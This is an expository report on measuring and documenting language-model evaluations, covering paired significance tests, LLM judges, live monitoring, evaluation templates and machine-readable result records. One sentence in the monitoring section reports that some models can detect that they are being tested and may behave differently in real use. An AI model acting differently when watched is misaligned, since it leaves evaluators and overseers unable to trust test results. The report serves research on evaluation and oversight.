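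Such an alarm doesn't show whether the model has become better or worse. Finding out requires testing its behaviour, and the results also depend on the settings. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) first compared two samples of answers from the same unchanged model to measure how much they differed through noise alone. Kaplan then fine-tuned small models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, one model's answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful. But when reasoning was switched off, the same model's behaviour got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A monitoring team that tested only with reasoning on would have missed a problem that could appear as soon as a customer turned reasoning off to save money.

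### Deciding whether an update is an improvement

Suppose a developer updates a model and its score on a 500-item benchmark falls from 80% to 77%. A reader who has only these two percentages has to treat them as independent results. With $p_A=0.80$, $p_B=0.77$ and $n=500$, the standard error of the difference is

$$SE_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n}+\frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}\approx 0.026$$

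or 2.6 percentage points. For the difference to be distinguishable from noise at the 95% level, it has to be about $1.96\times2.6\approx5.1$ points. A three-point fall is well within the noise.

Now suppose the developer kept instance-level data for both versions. These show that 25 items are newly wrong, 10 are newly right, and the other 465 have the same grade as before. Writing $b=25$ and $c=10$, the paired standard error is

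$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n}-\left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}\approx 0.012$$

or 1.2 points. The 95% interval for the fall runs from about 0.7 to 5.3 points, so the same three-point fall is now detectable. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the general formulas behind both calculations. Pairing helps because much of the uncertainty in a single score comes from whether the benchmark happened to contain easy or hard items, and both versions faced the same ones.

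The percentages alone can't tell a reader which conclusion is right. If 65 items were newly wrong and 50 newly right, the scores would still be 80% and 77%, but the paired standard error would be 2.1 points and the fall would not be detectable. A developer that doesn't want to release its test items could still publish the correlation between the two versions' item scores. From this and the two separate standard errors, Miller shows, anyone can work out the paired one:

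$$SE_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2\,SE_A\,SE_B\,\mathrm{Corr}(s_A,s_B)}$$

In the original example, the correlation is about 0.80, which again gives 1.2 points. Publishing this number reveals much less than publishing 500 questions and answers, but readers have to trust that the developer calculated it correctly.

Another approach is to ignore the 465 unchanged items. If the update had made no difference overall, each of the 35 changed grades would be equally likely to have improved or worsened, and the chance of 25 or more worsening would be about 0.8%. This is an exact one-sided McNemar test, which *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) uses to check whether making a model cheaper to run has made it worse. With enough items, the test can detect accuracy drops as small as 0.3%, but 500 is too few, since 0.3% of 500 is fewer than two answers.

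The example fits a small update to one model better than a comparison between two different models, where more grades usually change. Wang (2025) compared models in pairs across many benchmarks in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found a rule of thumb that the variance of the difference on each item is usually close to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is one model's accuracy. At 80% accuracy on 500 items, that implies about 80 changed grades rather than 35, which raises the detectable difference to about 3.5 points.

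A model may answer the same question differently each time, so running each item several times can recover some of the lost precision. Wang calls this variation prediction noise and finds that, once results are paired, it is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical comparison can detect a difference of 11 points without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2–4 points with pairing and averaging over runs.

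Some results look more precise than they are. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misunderstands one passage may get several questions wrong. Accounting for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 in Miller's analysis of real results. Records therefore need to show which items belong together. *evalci* (2026), a software library for these comparisons, uses only statistical methods that are decades old, but an analyst can't apply them without the item records.

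An update can also make a model less dependable without lowering its average accuracy. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) draws on tests of 14 models, with each task run five times. An agent that always fails the same tasks can have the same accuracy as one that fails different tasks on each run. However, users can plan around the first agent's failures much more easily. Overall reliability improved only marginally in models released between early 2024 and late 2025, while accuracy rose steadily. An evaluator needs the result of every run to notice this difference, because averaging the five runs hides how consistent they were.

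### Accuracy on the test and beyond it

Whether the three-point fall is real also depends on what the score is supposed to describe. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addresses this in its publication AI 800-3, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. They separate benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed items in the test, from generalised accuracy, which is performance on all the similar items that the test could have included. If $a(x)$ is the model's probability of answering item $x$ correctly, the two are

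$$A_{\text{benchmark}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a(x_i),\qquad A_{\text{generalised}}=\mathbb{E}_x[a(x)]$$

Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because the model's answers vary. If both versions in our example always gave the same answer to the same question, the fall on those 500 items would be exactly three points, with no error bar. The 1.2-point standard error applies to generalised accuracy, because it is calculated by treating the 500 items as a sample from a larger set. Developers usually want to make a claim about generalised accuracy, so they should say so and use the matching error bar. NIST's summary of the publication, *New Report*, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

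Keller and colleagues also propose using generalised linear mixed models, which other fields use widely but AI evaluators rarely do. In a simple version, the probability $p_{mi}$ that model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly depends on the model's ability $\theta_m$ and the item's difficulty $d_i$:

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}}=\theta_m-d_i,\qquad d_i\sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

The items are called "random" because the analyst treats their difficulties as draws from a distribution, which lets the analyst generalise to items outside the test. Keller and colleagues tried the approach on 22 language models and three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). It produced estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from simple averaging, but with narrower confidence intervals. The approach requires more assumptions, such as the shape of the difficulty distribution, and the narrower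 intervals are justified only if these assumptions are roughly right. An analyst can check some of them against the data.

For someone maintaining a test, the by-products may be more useful than the narrower intervals. Estimated difficulties can point to faulty questions, and on GPQA-Diamond they were only weakly related to the difficulty the question writers had assigned. The method also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged roughly 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but they answered individual questions more consistently when these were about tables than when they were about logical fallacies. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (2026) applies a similar statistical model to successive versions of Google's Gemini, with separate difficulties for 428 items and nine subtests. A developer deciding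 on an update would want something close to this analysis, which cannot be done from a table of percentages.

### Replacing tests and judges

A saturated test can still detect a large decline, but it leaves little room to show improvement. An analysis by Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, describes ToxiGen, a safety benchmark about toxic language, as "fairly saturated", with an average score of 92% across models. With records of each item's results over time, maintainers can see whether the remaining errors come from difficult questions or wrong answer keys, and which items still separate good models from better ones. Leaks of test items into training data are harder to spot. If maintainers know when each item became public, they can check whether newer models do unusually well on the older items. They can also keep part of the test private and compare scores on the public and private parts,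 though a gap is good evidence of a leak only if the two parts are equally difficult.

Once maintainers replace or repair test items, new scores are no longer directly comparable with old ones. The Princeton researchers found that grading errors in τ-bench, a customer service test, distorted estimates of how well agents could predict their own success. An agent that was rightly confident it had solved a task looked overconfident if the answer key was wrong. When the researchers limited the analysis to verified tasks, these estimates improved for almost every agent. If evaluators have stored older models' answers, they can regrade them with a corrected key even after companies have withdrawn the models. But those models never answered any newly added questions, so maintainers need to run some models on both versions of the test before the older models are withdrawn.

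A company can also withdraw the LLM judge that an evaluation pipeline depends on, and so break the pipeline. The National Fair Housing Alliance, a US civil rights organisation, identified this risk while testing whether language models that recommend homes would create or amplify racial bias or steer buyers towards particular areas. Its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) calls the risk "endpoint volatility", describes it as a significant operational challenge, and asks for documented procedures for replacing the judge.

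Replacing the judge can break a comparison even when the software keeps running. Suppose that two versions of a model have true scores $q_A$ and $q_B$, and that the judge adds a constant bias $h$ to both. The bias cancels:

$$(q_B+h)-(q_A+h)=q_B-q_A$$

Kaplan argues that an imperfect judge can still detect drift, because its bias $h$ cancels when it grades both versions of a model, unless the change falls entirely within the judge's blind spots. If a new judge with bias $h'$ grades only the updated model, the difference in scores contains an extra $h'-h$, which a reader could mistake for a change in the model. Evaluators can estimate this extra term by having both judges grade the same stored answers while the old judge is still available. If the old judge passes 80% of them and the new one passes 76%, four points of any later fall could come from the judge. Subtracting those four points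 assumes that the bias stays constant, which may not hold if, for example, the judge favours long answers and the updated model writes longer ones. It is therefore safer to regrade both versions' answers with the new judge, which also requires stored answers.

### Records of a fixed test and live use

These records may still not help users, because a fixed test may have little to do with what they ask. In another NIST report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain that evaluators run most pre-release tests in controlled settings that leave out the variety of real use. Some models can also detect that they are being tested, so they may behave differently in real use.

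Anthropic's experience supports the objection. In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers, and in the worst hour one of them sent 16% of requests for Sonnet 4 to the wrong kind of server. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic's evaluations did not capture the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the company had relied too heavily on noisy tests. In 2026 its internal evaluations again failed at first to reproduce the problems Claude Code users were reporting.

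People who work on post-deployment monitoring say that developers should also measure live systems. Rao and colleagues sort this work into six categories: whether the system still functions as intended, whether its infrastructure gives consistent service, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with rules, and what large-scale effects it has. Fixed tests mainly help with the first. Complaints, incident reports and usage logs can reveal problems that no test designer anticipated. However, users and their tasks change from week to week, so a rise in complaints doesn't show whether the model got worse or people started asking it harder questions. Rerunning the same test can help distinguish between these explanations.

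Complaints prompted the Claude Code investigation, in which Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and checked the effect with a wider range of tests than before. On one test, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 each showed a fall of 3%, and Anthropic reverted the prompt. The investigation depended on a record of what had changed and a stable test to run with and without the change. Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. After the 2025 bugs, it also committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

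Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they lacked trusted standards for live monitoring and often didn't know what to measure. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, but it collects expert views and doesn't test which methods work. Privacy is a particularly difficult constraint because logs contain users' conversations. Anthropic's privacy controls slowed its 2025 investigation by limiting engineers' access to the conversations they needed to reproduce the bugs.

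Outsiders usually have no access to these logs. Often their only practical way to monitor a model is to rerun a documented test through the public service, though this method has limits. They need the original settings and answers, preferably in a shared record that nobody can quietly alter. They also need to hear about changes, which some laws now require developers to disclose. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a stronger option, in which the provider's hardware signs each answer with proof of the exact weights and configuration that produced it. An auditor who had tested a model before release could then check that the public was using the same one. But the provider would have to cooperate, and the necessary infrastructure does not yet exist at commercial scale.

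## Templates for describing a test and a model's results

An outsider who wants to rerun a test depends on what its makers and the model's developer wrote down. Templates make these records more uniform by giving everyone the same headings or questions. Two recent templates differ mainly in that Eval Factsheets, from Meta, describe a test, while EvalCards, from researchers in Copenhagen, describe one model's results on many tests. Both build on older templates for datasets, models, services and benchmarks. Those older templates record much more about what goes into a score than about how someone produced it.

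### The forerunners

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows its idea from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics and test results. Its questions about a dataset cover motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. Some of these questions suit a benchmark well, such as whether the items are a sample from a larger set, which errors its makers know about, and whether the dataset relies on websites that might change. But a datasheet covers only the data. Even a perfect one for MMLU wouldn't have explained LLaMA 65B's conflicting scores, because all three versions of the test used the same questions.

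*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed the model card, a document of one or two pages with nine sections, including intended use, metrics, evaluation data and ethical considerations. It also recommended reporting results separately for different groups of people. Its two examples were a model that detects smiles in photographs and one that detects toxic comments. Models like these return a number, so an important choice for the evaluator is the threshold above which a face counts as smiling, and the template has an entry for decision thresholds. It has no entry for the wording of prompts, the harness or the rule for grading free text. Leaving these out was reasonable for a smile detector, but developers now use the name "model card" for reports on language models, whose scores depend on all three.

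*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues at IBM, 2018) adapts the supplier's declaration of conformity, which many industries use to describe a product's origins and testing. A company offering an AI service would fill in a FactSheet for its customers, covering the service's purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance. Like a model card, a FactSheet includes test results but has no set way to describe how the tester obtained them, a criticism that *Eval Factsheets* makes of both templates.

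*BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024), the closest forerunner, is a template for describing the benchmark itself. It has 30 fields in six sections, including the benchmark's goal, out-of-scope uses, data source, metrics, formulas and guidance on interpreting scores. One of the paper's examples compares two benchmarks that might both appear under "harmful output". BBQ has 58,492 questions designed to reveal social stereotypes in a model's answers, while RealToxicityPrompts has 100,000 sentence openings and uses an automated classifier to judge whether the model continues them offensively. By comparing the two cards, a social media company worried about offensive text can see that it needs RealToxicityPrompts.

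A BenchmarkCard doesn't cover how a developer used or modified the benchmark. For example, OpenAI turned ProtocolQA's multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. A card for the original benchmark would have stayed accurate, but it would have misled anyone who used it to interpret OpenAI's score.

Sokol and colleagues tested their template on people, which is unusual among these proposals. They used the language model gpt-4o-mini to draft 100 cards from published papers, then interviewed ten benchmark users and surveyed the benchmarks' creators. The users liked how short and structured the cards were, but more than half suggested adding sample questions and answers and comparisons with similar benchmarks, which would make the cards longer. Ten of the 25 creators who replied found their card correct or in need of only minor fixes. Others corrected dataset sizes and descriptions of methods,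 or objected that some of the listed risks did not apply. Sokol and colleagues say the creators largely confirmed the cards' accuracy, but ten out of 25 is not a high rate for documents that people may use in place of the paper.

Those errors are also relevant to whether software should fill in templates at all. Gebru and colleagues say that datasheets are not meant to be automated, because writing one by hand makes a dataset's creators think about their choices while they can still change them. The argument for preregistration is similar. Automation is much more attractive for the thousands of existing benchmarks and models, because it is too late to change their design and they may otherwise have no card.

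### Eval Factsheets describe the test

In December 2025, Bordes, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *Eval Factsheets*, proposed a template for describing any evaluation method, including human grading and tests that run a model's code. They arrived at five dimensions after analysing hundreds of evaluations of language, vision, speech and other systems. Meta's *Eval Factsheet*, the online form based on the proposal, has 27 fields:

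| Dimension | Fields | What the evaluator enters |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 6 | Name, short description, makers, links to the code and paper, release date |
| Scope | 5 | Intended use, capabilities tested, broader properties such as robustness or fairness, types of input and output |
| Structure | 5 | Source of the items, source of the reference answers, number of items, data splits, whether the items are fixed or change |
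| Method | 5 | Who or what grades the answers, step-by-step procedure, access to the model required, whether there is a private test set, details of that set |
| Alignment | 6 | Evidence of validity, score on a validity checklist, baseline results, robustness checks, known weaknesses, related benchmarks |

"Alignment" here means the fit between a test and what it is supposed to measure, not an AI system's fit with human goals. The validity checklist is by Bean and colleagues. The form therefore covers validity directly, unlike a list of prompts and settings, although the people who fill it in are usually the ones who built the test.

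The intended use matters because a test that is good for one purpose may be poor for another. Bordes and colleagues distinguish four uses: developing a model, choosing between models, deciding whether to deploy one, and research. A team training a model wants fast tests with detailed error reports. Someone deciding whether to deploy it cares more about rare failures with serious consequences, which a fast test can easily miss.

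The procedure field could hold most of the pipeline details covered so far. Bordes and colleagues break an evaluation procedure into seven steps: choosing and preparing the inputs, prompting the model, setting the generation parameters, cleaning up the output, scoring it, combining the scores, and analysing and reporting the results. But all seven go into a single free-text box on the form, which an evaluator can complete with two sentences or two pages.

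Some of the questions are mandatory and others recommended. Bordes and colleagues say they prioritized mandatory questions that help others reproduce the evaluation, and made fuller coverage optional so that people with little time could still take part. They don't list the mandatory questions, so readers of the paper can't tell what information every completed factsheet must contain.

### A factsheet for a test with an LLM judge

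For tests that use an LLM judge, Bordes and colleagues recommend documenting the judge model, how it is prompted, its temperature, and how often it agrees with people or other judges. They also filled in a sheet for MT-Bench, a 2023 conversation test that uses GPT-4 to grade answers. Some of the sheet's entries appear below, next to details that someone would still need to repeat the test.

| Field | Entry on Meta's sheet | Still needed |
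|---|---|---|
| Judge | A language model, GPT-4 | Dated version, full judging prompt, temperature |
| Procedure | Two models answer the same question, GPT-4 picks a winner, and the wins determine Elo ratings (as in chess) | Settings for the two models, treatment of ties |
| Number of items | 80 two-turn questions in eight categories | – |
| Fixed or changing | A continuous arena with periodic updates | A correction, since the 80 questions are fixed |
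| Evidence of validity | GPT-4 agrees with human preferences 80% of the time | Who the people were and how many comparisons they made |
| Robustness | Answers shown in both orders; Claude-2 agrees with GPT-4 75% of the time; results stable across three judging prompts | The three prompts and the size of the differences |
| Known weaknesses | Judge prefers certain styles; English only; few questions | How much style affects the result |

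The sheet tells readers quite a lot. They learn that the judge has a known bias towards certain styles and that the evaluators controlled for the order of the answers. From the number of questions they can also estimate the noise. If two models are equally good and each question produces one winner, the standard error of a model's win rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times0.5}{80}}\approx 0.056$$

or 5.6 percentage points. A model would have to win roughly 61% of the comparisons before the result was clearly distinguishable from a tie.

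But "GPT-4" is not enough to identify the judge, because OpenAI released several versions under that name. Meta's form has one field for the type of judge and no separate fields for its version, prompt or temperature, so it is easy to leave out details that the paper recommends reporting.

The entry about a continuous arena looks like a mix-up with Chatbot Arena, a live website where people vote on answers from anonymous models, which the same sheet lists as a similar benchmark. A careful reader can spot the mistake because a benchmark with 80 fixed questions isn't a continuous arena. The other examples have gaps too. The HumanEval sheet leaves the number of items blank, though it mentions the 164 problems under known weaknesses. If the form's designers make slips like these on three famous benchmarks, other people will probably make more, and someone will have to check the sheets.

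A good sheet has the advantage that its makers write it once and every developer who uses the test can link to it. The EvalEval Coalition has adapted the tool for Every Eval Ever, its shared collection of evaluation results. In its *Eval Factsheets* instructions, the coalition says that each evaluation in the collection should have a factsheet stored in the same folder.

### EvalCards describe a model's results

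Someone choosing a model usually starts with the model, and wants to know how it did on many tests. EvalCards are for this reader. Dhar, Sanchez Villegas and colleagues (2025), in *EvalCards*, a proposal they revised in October 2026, reviewed 68 papers and identified three problems with current reports:

- **Reproducibility:** reports leave out details, such as metrics and prompts, that others need to repeat a test.
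- **Accessibility:** results are scattered across papers and appendices, where readers struggle to find them.
- **Accountability:** reports are too vague for outsiders to hold a developer to its claims, especially about safety.

Dhar and colleagues propose a one-page card with results for capabilities and safety. Each capability row names a benchmark and gives the metric, the prompting setup and the score. They say the card should be "easy to write, easy to understand, and hard to miss". To make it hard to miss, they want it displayed wherever people get the model, such as a download page or the site where users pay for access. A developer could keep the card in a file called eval.md alongside the usual documentation, and should also include it in papers and technical blog posts.

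The framework also gives outsiders a way to challenge a claim, which could help their findings reach the developer. However, the sample card has no field for this, or for the harness, the judge, the number of test items or the uncertainty of a score.

Dhar and colleagues tried to make cards for three models from their public documentation. The easiest was OLMo 2 (the 7B Instruct version), from Ai2, which publishes its models unusually openly. They found which metric each score used for all nine capability rows, but often had to look it up in other papers and on benchmark websites. The prompting conditions differed between benchmarks, and the results were spread over several tables in the paper and its appendix.

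They had less success with the other two. The card for Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen3-4B-Base lacks the metric in six of its 11 capability rows, and the card for Google's closed model Gemini Flash 2.0 lacks it in all 13.

A missing metric can make a score almost impossible to interpret. Coding tests, for example, may report the share of problems a model solves on its first attempt (pass@1) or the share it solves at least once in ten attempts (pass@10). If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and the attempts are independent, its pass@1 is 30% but its pass@10 is

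$$1-(1-0.3)^{10}\approx 97\%$$

The three cards rank as one would expect, with the most open developer leaving the fewest gaps. But three models are too few to show a general pattern, and the cards cover different benchmarks. A blank may also mean that Dhar and colleagues missed information that was available elsewhere. For their purposes that is still a failure, because the card is supposed to save readers the search.

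OLMo 2 did badly on safety reporting. Its developers gave a single average over six safety datasets, with no separate scores. Suppose such an average were 90%. Each dataset might have scored 90%, or five might have scored 98% and the sixth 50%. With an average of $A$ percent, all a reader can conclude about the worst dataset is that it scored at least

$$6A-500$$

percent, which is 40% when $A$ is 90. So a reassuring average is compatible with a model that fails most of a test on, say, toxicity. Dhar and colleagues could not recover the six scores, and without them no card could show how the model handled toxicity, bias or hallucination individually. A template can expose a gap like this, but only the developer can fill it.

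### One result in both templates

Suppose a developer announces that its model scored 71% on a benchmark of 400 customer complaints. The model drafts a reply to each complaint, and an LLM judge decides whether the reply resolves it. The benchmark's makers have published an Eval Factsheet, and the developer publishes an EvalCard.

| What a reader may want to know | Eval Factsheet | EvalCard |
|---|---|---|
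| What the test is meant to measure | Yes | Little beyond the benchmark's name |
| How many complaints there are and where they came from | Yes | No |
| Which model scored 71% | No | Yes |
| How the developer prompted the model | Only the standard procedure | Yes |
| Which judge graded the replies | Only the standard judge | No |
| How often the judge agrees with people | Yes | No |
| Which harness the developer used | No | No |
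| How uncertain the 71% is | No | No |

A reader with both documents can work out some of the missing information. The 71% score in the card and the sample size of 400 in the factsheet give a standard error of about 2.3 points and a 95% interval from roughly 67% to 75%.

That interval assumes the judge is always right. Suppose the factsheet reports that the judge agrees with human graders on 80% of replies, and that this also holds for the new model. The judge then graded 80 of the 400 replies differently than people would have. If it was too lenient every time, people would have passed only 204 replies, or 51%. If it was too strict every time, they would have passed 364, or 91%. The human pass rate is probably somewhere in between, but the agreement rate alone doesn't show where. Reporting the two kinds of error separately would be more informative: how often the judge passes replies that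 people would fail, and how often it fails replies that people would pass.

A worse problem arises if the developer replaced the standard judge with a newer one. The factsheet and the card could both be accurate, yet a reader who combined them would apply the old judge's agreement rate to the new judge's grades. The factsheet describes how the test should run and the card describes the results, so changes made during the run can go unrecorded. Dhar and colleagues suggest linking each result on an EvalCard to a BenchmarkCard. This would make the background easier to find, but readers would still need a record of the run itself to learn of such changes.

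### A short card or a complete one

Dhar and colleagues defend the short card by arguing that the open-ended descriptions in model cards can overwhelm readers with less technical expertise, and that most users of general-purpose models mainly need to know what a model can and can't do. The apartment price experiments give this some indirect support, since people who saw more of a model's workings were worse at catching its large mistakes.

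Deciding what to cut from a card is difficult. Readers who don't know what a harness is won't notice if the card omits it, but they may still pick the wrong model because two developers used different harnesses. After the dispute over LLaMA 65B, there is a strong case for naming the harness on even the shortest card, along with the judge, if there is one. Each would take one line. Full prompts and item-by-item results take much more room and matter mostly to people who intend to check the score, so a link to them is enough.

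Dhar and colleagues say that EvalCards don't prescribe benchmarks and only require clarity about what was tested and how. This is a fair but limited reply to the possible objection that any fixed format is premature while the field still disagrees about which benchmarks are good. The choice of fields also influences what people report, and a card with no field for uncertainty makes it normal to leave uncertainty out. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their list of fields is incomplete and mention cost, speed and environmental impact as possible additions.

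The EvalCards paper also acknowledges that it does not test whether the cards help anyone. There were no user studies and no trial of the card on a real model-sharing site, so "easy to understand" is an untested goal. The evidence for Eval Factsheets is no stronger. Three completed sheets show that the form can accommodate quite different tests, but not that it helps readers make better decisions. The interviews about BenchmarkCards come closer, but eight of the ten participants were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers, and their saying that a card would help does not show that they would choose a better benchmark because of it.

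The coalition's own *Evaluation Cards* paper says that earlier efforts remain "proposals on paper" without the software to produce them at scale. Better software would make cards easier to produce, but it wouldn't show which fields readers need. Researchers could test this in a fairly cheap experiment by giving people the same results on a one-page card, in a full factsheet or in the original report, and asking them to choose a model for a particular job. Some of the results should be easy to misinterpret, such as two scores from different harnesses. If readers of the short card misinterpret them more often, the card is too short. If readers of the full factsheet do no better because they never reach the relevant line, adding fields won't help. In a second experiment, several people could fill in the same template from the same paper, which would show how often they disagree about what the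 paper reports.

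## Machine-readable evaluation records and what they reveal

Every Eval Ever, from the EvalEval Coalition, combines a data format for describing evaluation runs, which neither template covers, with a public collection of results in that format. When Batzner and colleagues described it in June 2026, the collection had about 230,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, drawn from 31 formats. The coalition's second project, Evaluation Cards, joins such results to information about the benchmarks and models and shows what is missing.

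### What one record contains

An Every Eval Ever record is a small file in JSON, a text format that people can read and software can process. It describes one run of one model in up to five blocks:

1. The source block names who produced the result, their relationship to the model's developer, and whether the result comes from the run's own log or from a published document.
2. The model block names the model and the online service or local software that ran it.
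3. The configuration block holds generation settings, such as temperature and maximum output length.
4. The results block gives each score with its metric, the metric's range and whether higher is better. It has room for a standard error or confidence interval.
5. An optional companion file holds instance-level data and, for agents, can include every tool call.

The *Evaluation Cards* paper reproduces a record from Writer, an AI company that tested Moonshot's Kimi-K2-Thinking on GPQA-Diamond in April 2026. Some of the record's fields appear below.

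| Field | Value | Mistake it helps a reader avoid |
|---|---|---|
| `evaluator_relationship` | third_party | Taking the score for Moonshot's own |
| `eval_library` | wasp, version 0.3.0 | Assuming a better-known harness produced it |
| `served_model` | sglang/moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Thinking | Assuming Writer used Moonshot's service, when it ran the model with SGLang |
| `hf_repo` | reasoningMIA/gpqa_diamond | Assuming the questions came from the benchmark's original repository |
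| `metric_unit` | proportion | Reading 0.84 as 0.84% |
| `lower_is_better` | false | Reading the score as an error rate |
| `score` | 0.8434343434343434 | Treating a rounded score as exact |
| `evaluation_timestamp` | April 18, 2026 | Applying the result to a later version of the model |

Writer's record gives the score to enough decimal places to work out how many questions the model got right. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and 167/198 is 0.843434..., so the model almost certainly got 167 right in a single pass. That gives a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. The format has a field for the standard error, but Writer's record doesn't use it.

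Recording the metric precisely also matters because one name can cover several calculations. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. If $L$ is the model's total prediction loss on the text, then

$$\text{perplexity}=e^{L/N}$$

where $N$ may be the number of tokens or the number of words. Batzner and colleagues report that Llama-2-7B scores 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word on the same text. Someone who compared the first number with the second after compressing the model would wrongly conclude that compression had badly damaged it. There is no fixed correction either, since the gap is 3.3 for Llama-2-7B but only 1.4 for another model, OPT-6.7B.

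### How results enter the collection

Converters spare evaluators from filling in these fields by hand. The project provides them for HELM, EleutherAI's harness and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect AI. HELM saves each run as several files, so its converter takes the prompts and answers from one, the model's details from another and the average scores from a third. Volunteers have written more converters for public leaderboards.

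A converter can add errors. If an item in an EleutherAI log has no numeric score, the converter gives it a zero and marks the answer wrong. An analyst counting the model's mistakes would include ungraded answers. This is an odd choice for a project whose rule is to leave unknown generation settings blank instead of filling in a default.

Next, validation software checks that the required fields are present, that each value has the right type and that any companion file exists. It also warns about likely duplicates. A maintainer then reviews the submission. These checks catch malformed records, but they can't detect a plausible but false value, such as a recorded temperature of 0 when the evaluator used 1.

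The project accepts partial records because a strict standard would exclude most existing results. HELM's entry for GPT-4o, for example, lists both the harness version and the service that ran the model as "unknown". Such gaps are common. Batzner and colleagues found that temperature and maximum output length were each present only 23% of the time when they weighted the 31 formats equally.

Every run gets its own random identifier, so the collection can hold conflicting results. For example, it can include both of LLaMA 65B's MMLU scores, each with the name of its harness, and the maintainers don't rule on which is correct. If a developer complained that a leaderboard had used an outdated harness, the maintainers would likewise keep the record, mark it as disputed and invite the developer to submit a new run.

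To correct an accepted record, the contributor adds a new one without overwriting the original, and the two records link to each other. A retracted record also stays in the collection, with a flag and a short reason, so that researchers who used it can still trace their results. This permanence suits outside monitoring, but the procedure remains largely untried because there had been no disputes when the paper came out.

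### Rerunning 14 HELM benchmarks

Batzner and colleagues used the format to check whether they could reproduce published results. They reran 14 HELM benchmarks on three older open models (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) and compared the results with HELM's official records, 42 comparisons in all. They matched individual questions by a hash, a code that is computed from the text of the prompt and its correct answer and changes if that text changes.

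The matching found shared questions in 39 of the 42 comparisons. All three failures were on Entity-Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same item. Each side had 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers, but none of the questions were the same. HELM picks these questions at random from a table, using a fixed seed meant to give everyone the same sample. Different versions of pandas, a data-processing library, put the table's rows in a different order, so the same seed produced different samples. Anyone who had matched the questions by number would have found a perfect overlap and compared answers to different questions.

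Among the comparisons that matched, the largest disagreement was for Pythia on a test of reasoning from written facts and rules. HELM's official record contained blank answers, all with a score of zero. Pythia had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which HELM's settings treated as the signal to stop. The local run, which used different serving software, produced non-empty answers and earned some points. The shared records showed the blanks, but Batzner and colleagues had to consult HELM's own files to explain them.

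On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the official and local scores agreed about 92% of the time for all three models. The test uses a temperature of 1.0, so some disagreement is normal. If a model has probability $p$ of earning a point on any attempt, two independent runs agree with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

This equals 92% when $p$ is only about 4%, because both runs nearly always fail. High agreement on a hard test can therefore come mostly from shared failures, so readers need the success rate to interpret it. HELM had also stored one answer per question while the local run stored five, so the two sides weren't quite equivalent.

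IBM Research writes that overall "the results aligned nicely". The experiment covers small models with public weights and questions that take one answer each, which is about the easiest case for reproduction. Agents are harder, as other results in the collection suggest. CORE-Bench Hard asks agents to reproduce the findings of published papers, and the collection includes scores for two Anthropic models under two scaffolds:

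| Model | Claude Code scaffold | CORE-Agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |

The newer model scores much higher than the older one with one scaffold and lower with the other. The percentages are based on 45 tasks, so the lower score reflects a difference of four tasks and could be noise. But noise probably doesn't explain the 16 extra tasks that Opus 4.5 solved with Claude Code, and a record that omitted the scaffold's name would hide this difference.

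### Joining a score to its benchmark and model

A record of a run doesn't include the benchmark's purpose or the model's release date. Evaluation Cards gets benchmarks' purposes from Auto-BenchmarkCards, software that uses a language model to fill in BenchmarkCards from papers and dataset pages. It gets models' release dates and sizes from public catalogues.

The system was also based on a review of 52 papers and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. *Evaluation Cards* gives 10 interviews and 101,843 results in its abstract but 12 interviews and 101,955 results in its body. This report uses the body's figures because the body lists 12 interviewees individually and repeats the larger result count for its snapshot of June 4, 2026. That snapshot covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with results from 30 organisations.

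The software first splits records that contain several scores. HELM's record for GPT-4o becomes six results, five for separate benchmarks and one for their mean, which the software labels as a summary and leaves out of wider averages. It then matches different names for the same thing. For example, it counts "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" as GPT-4o and keeps the date in another field. Finally, it attaches the benchmark's description.

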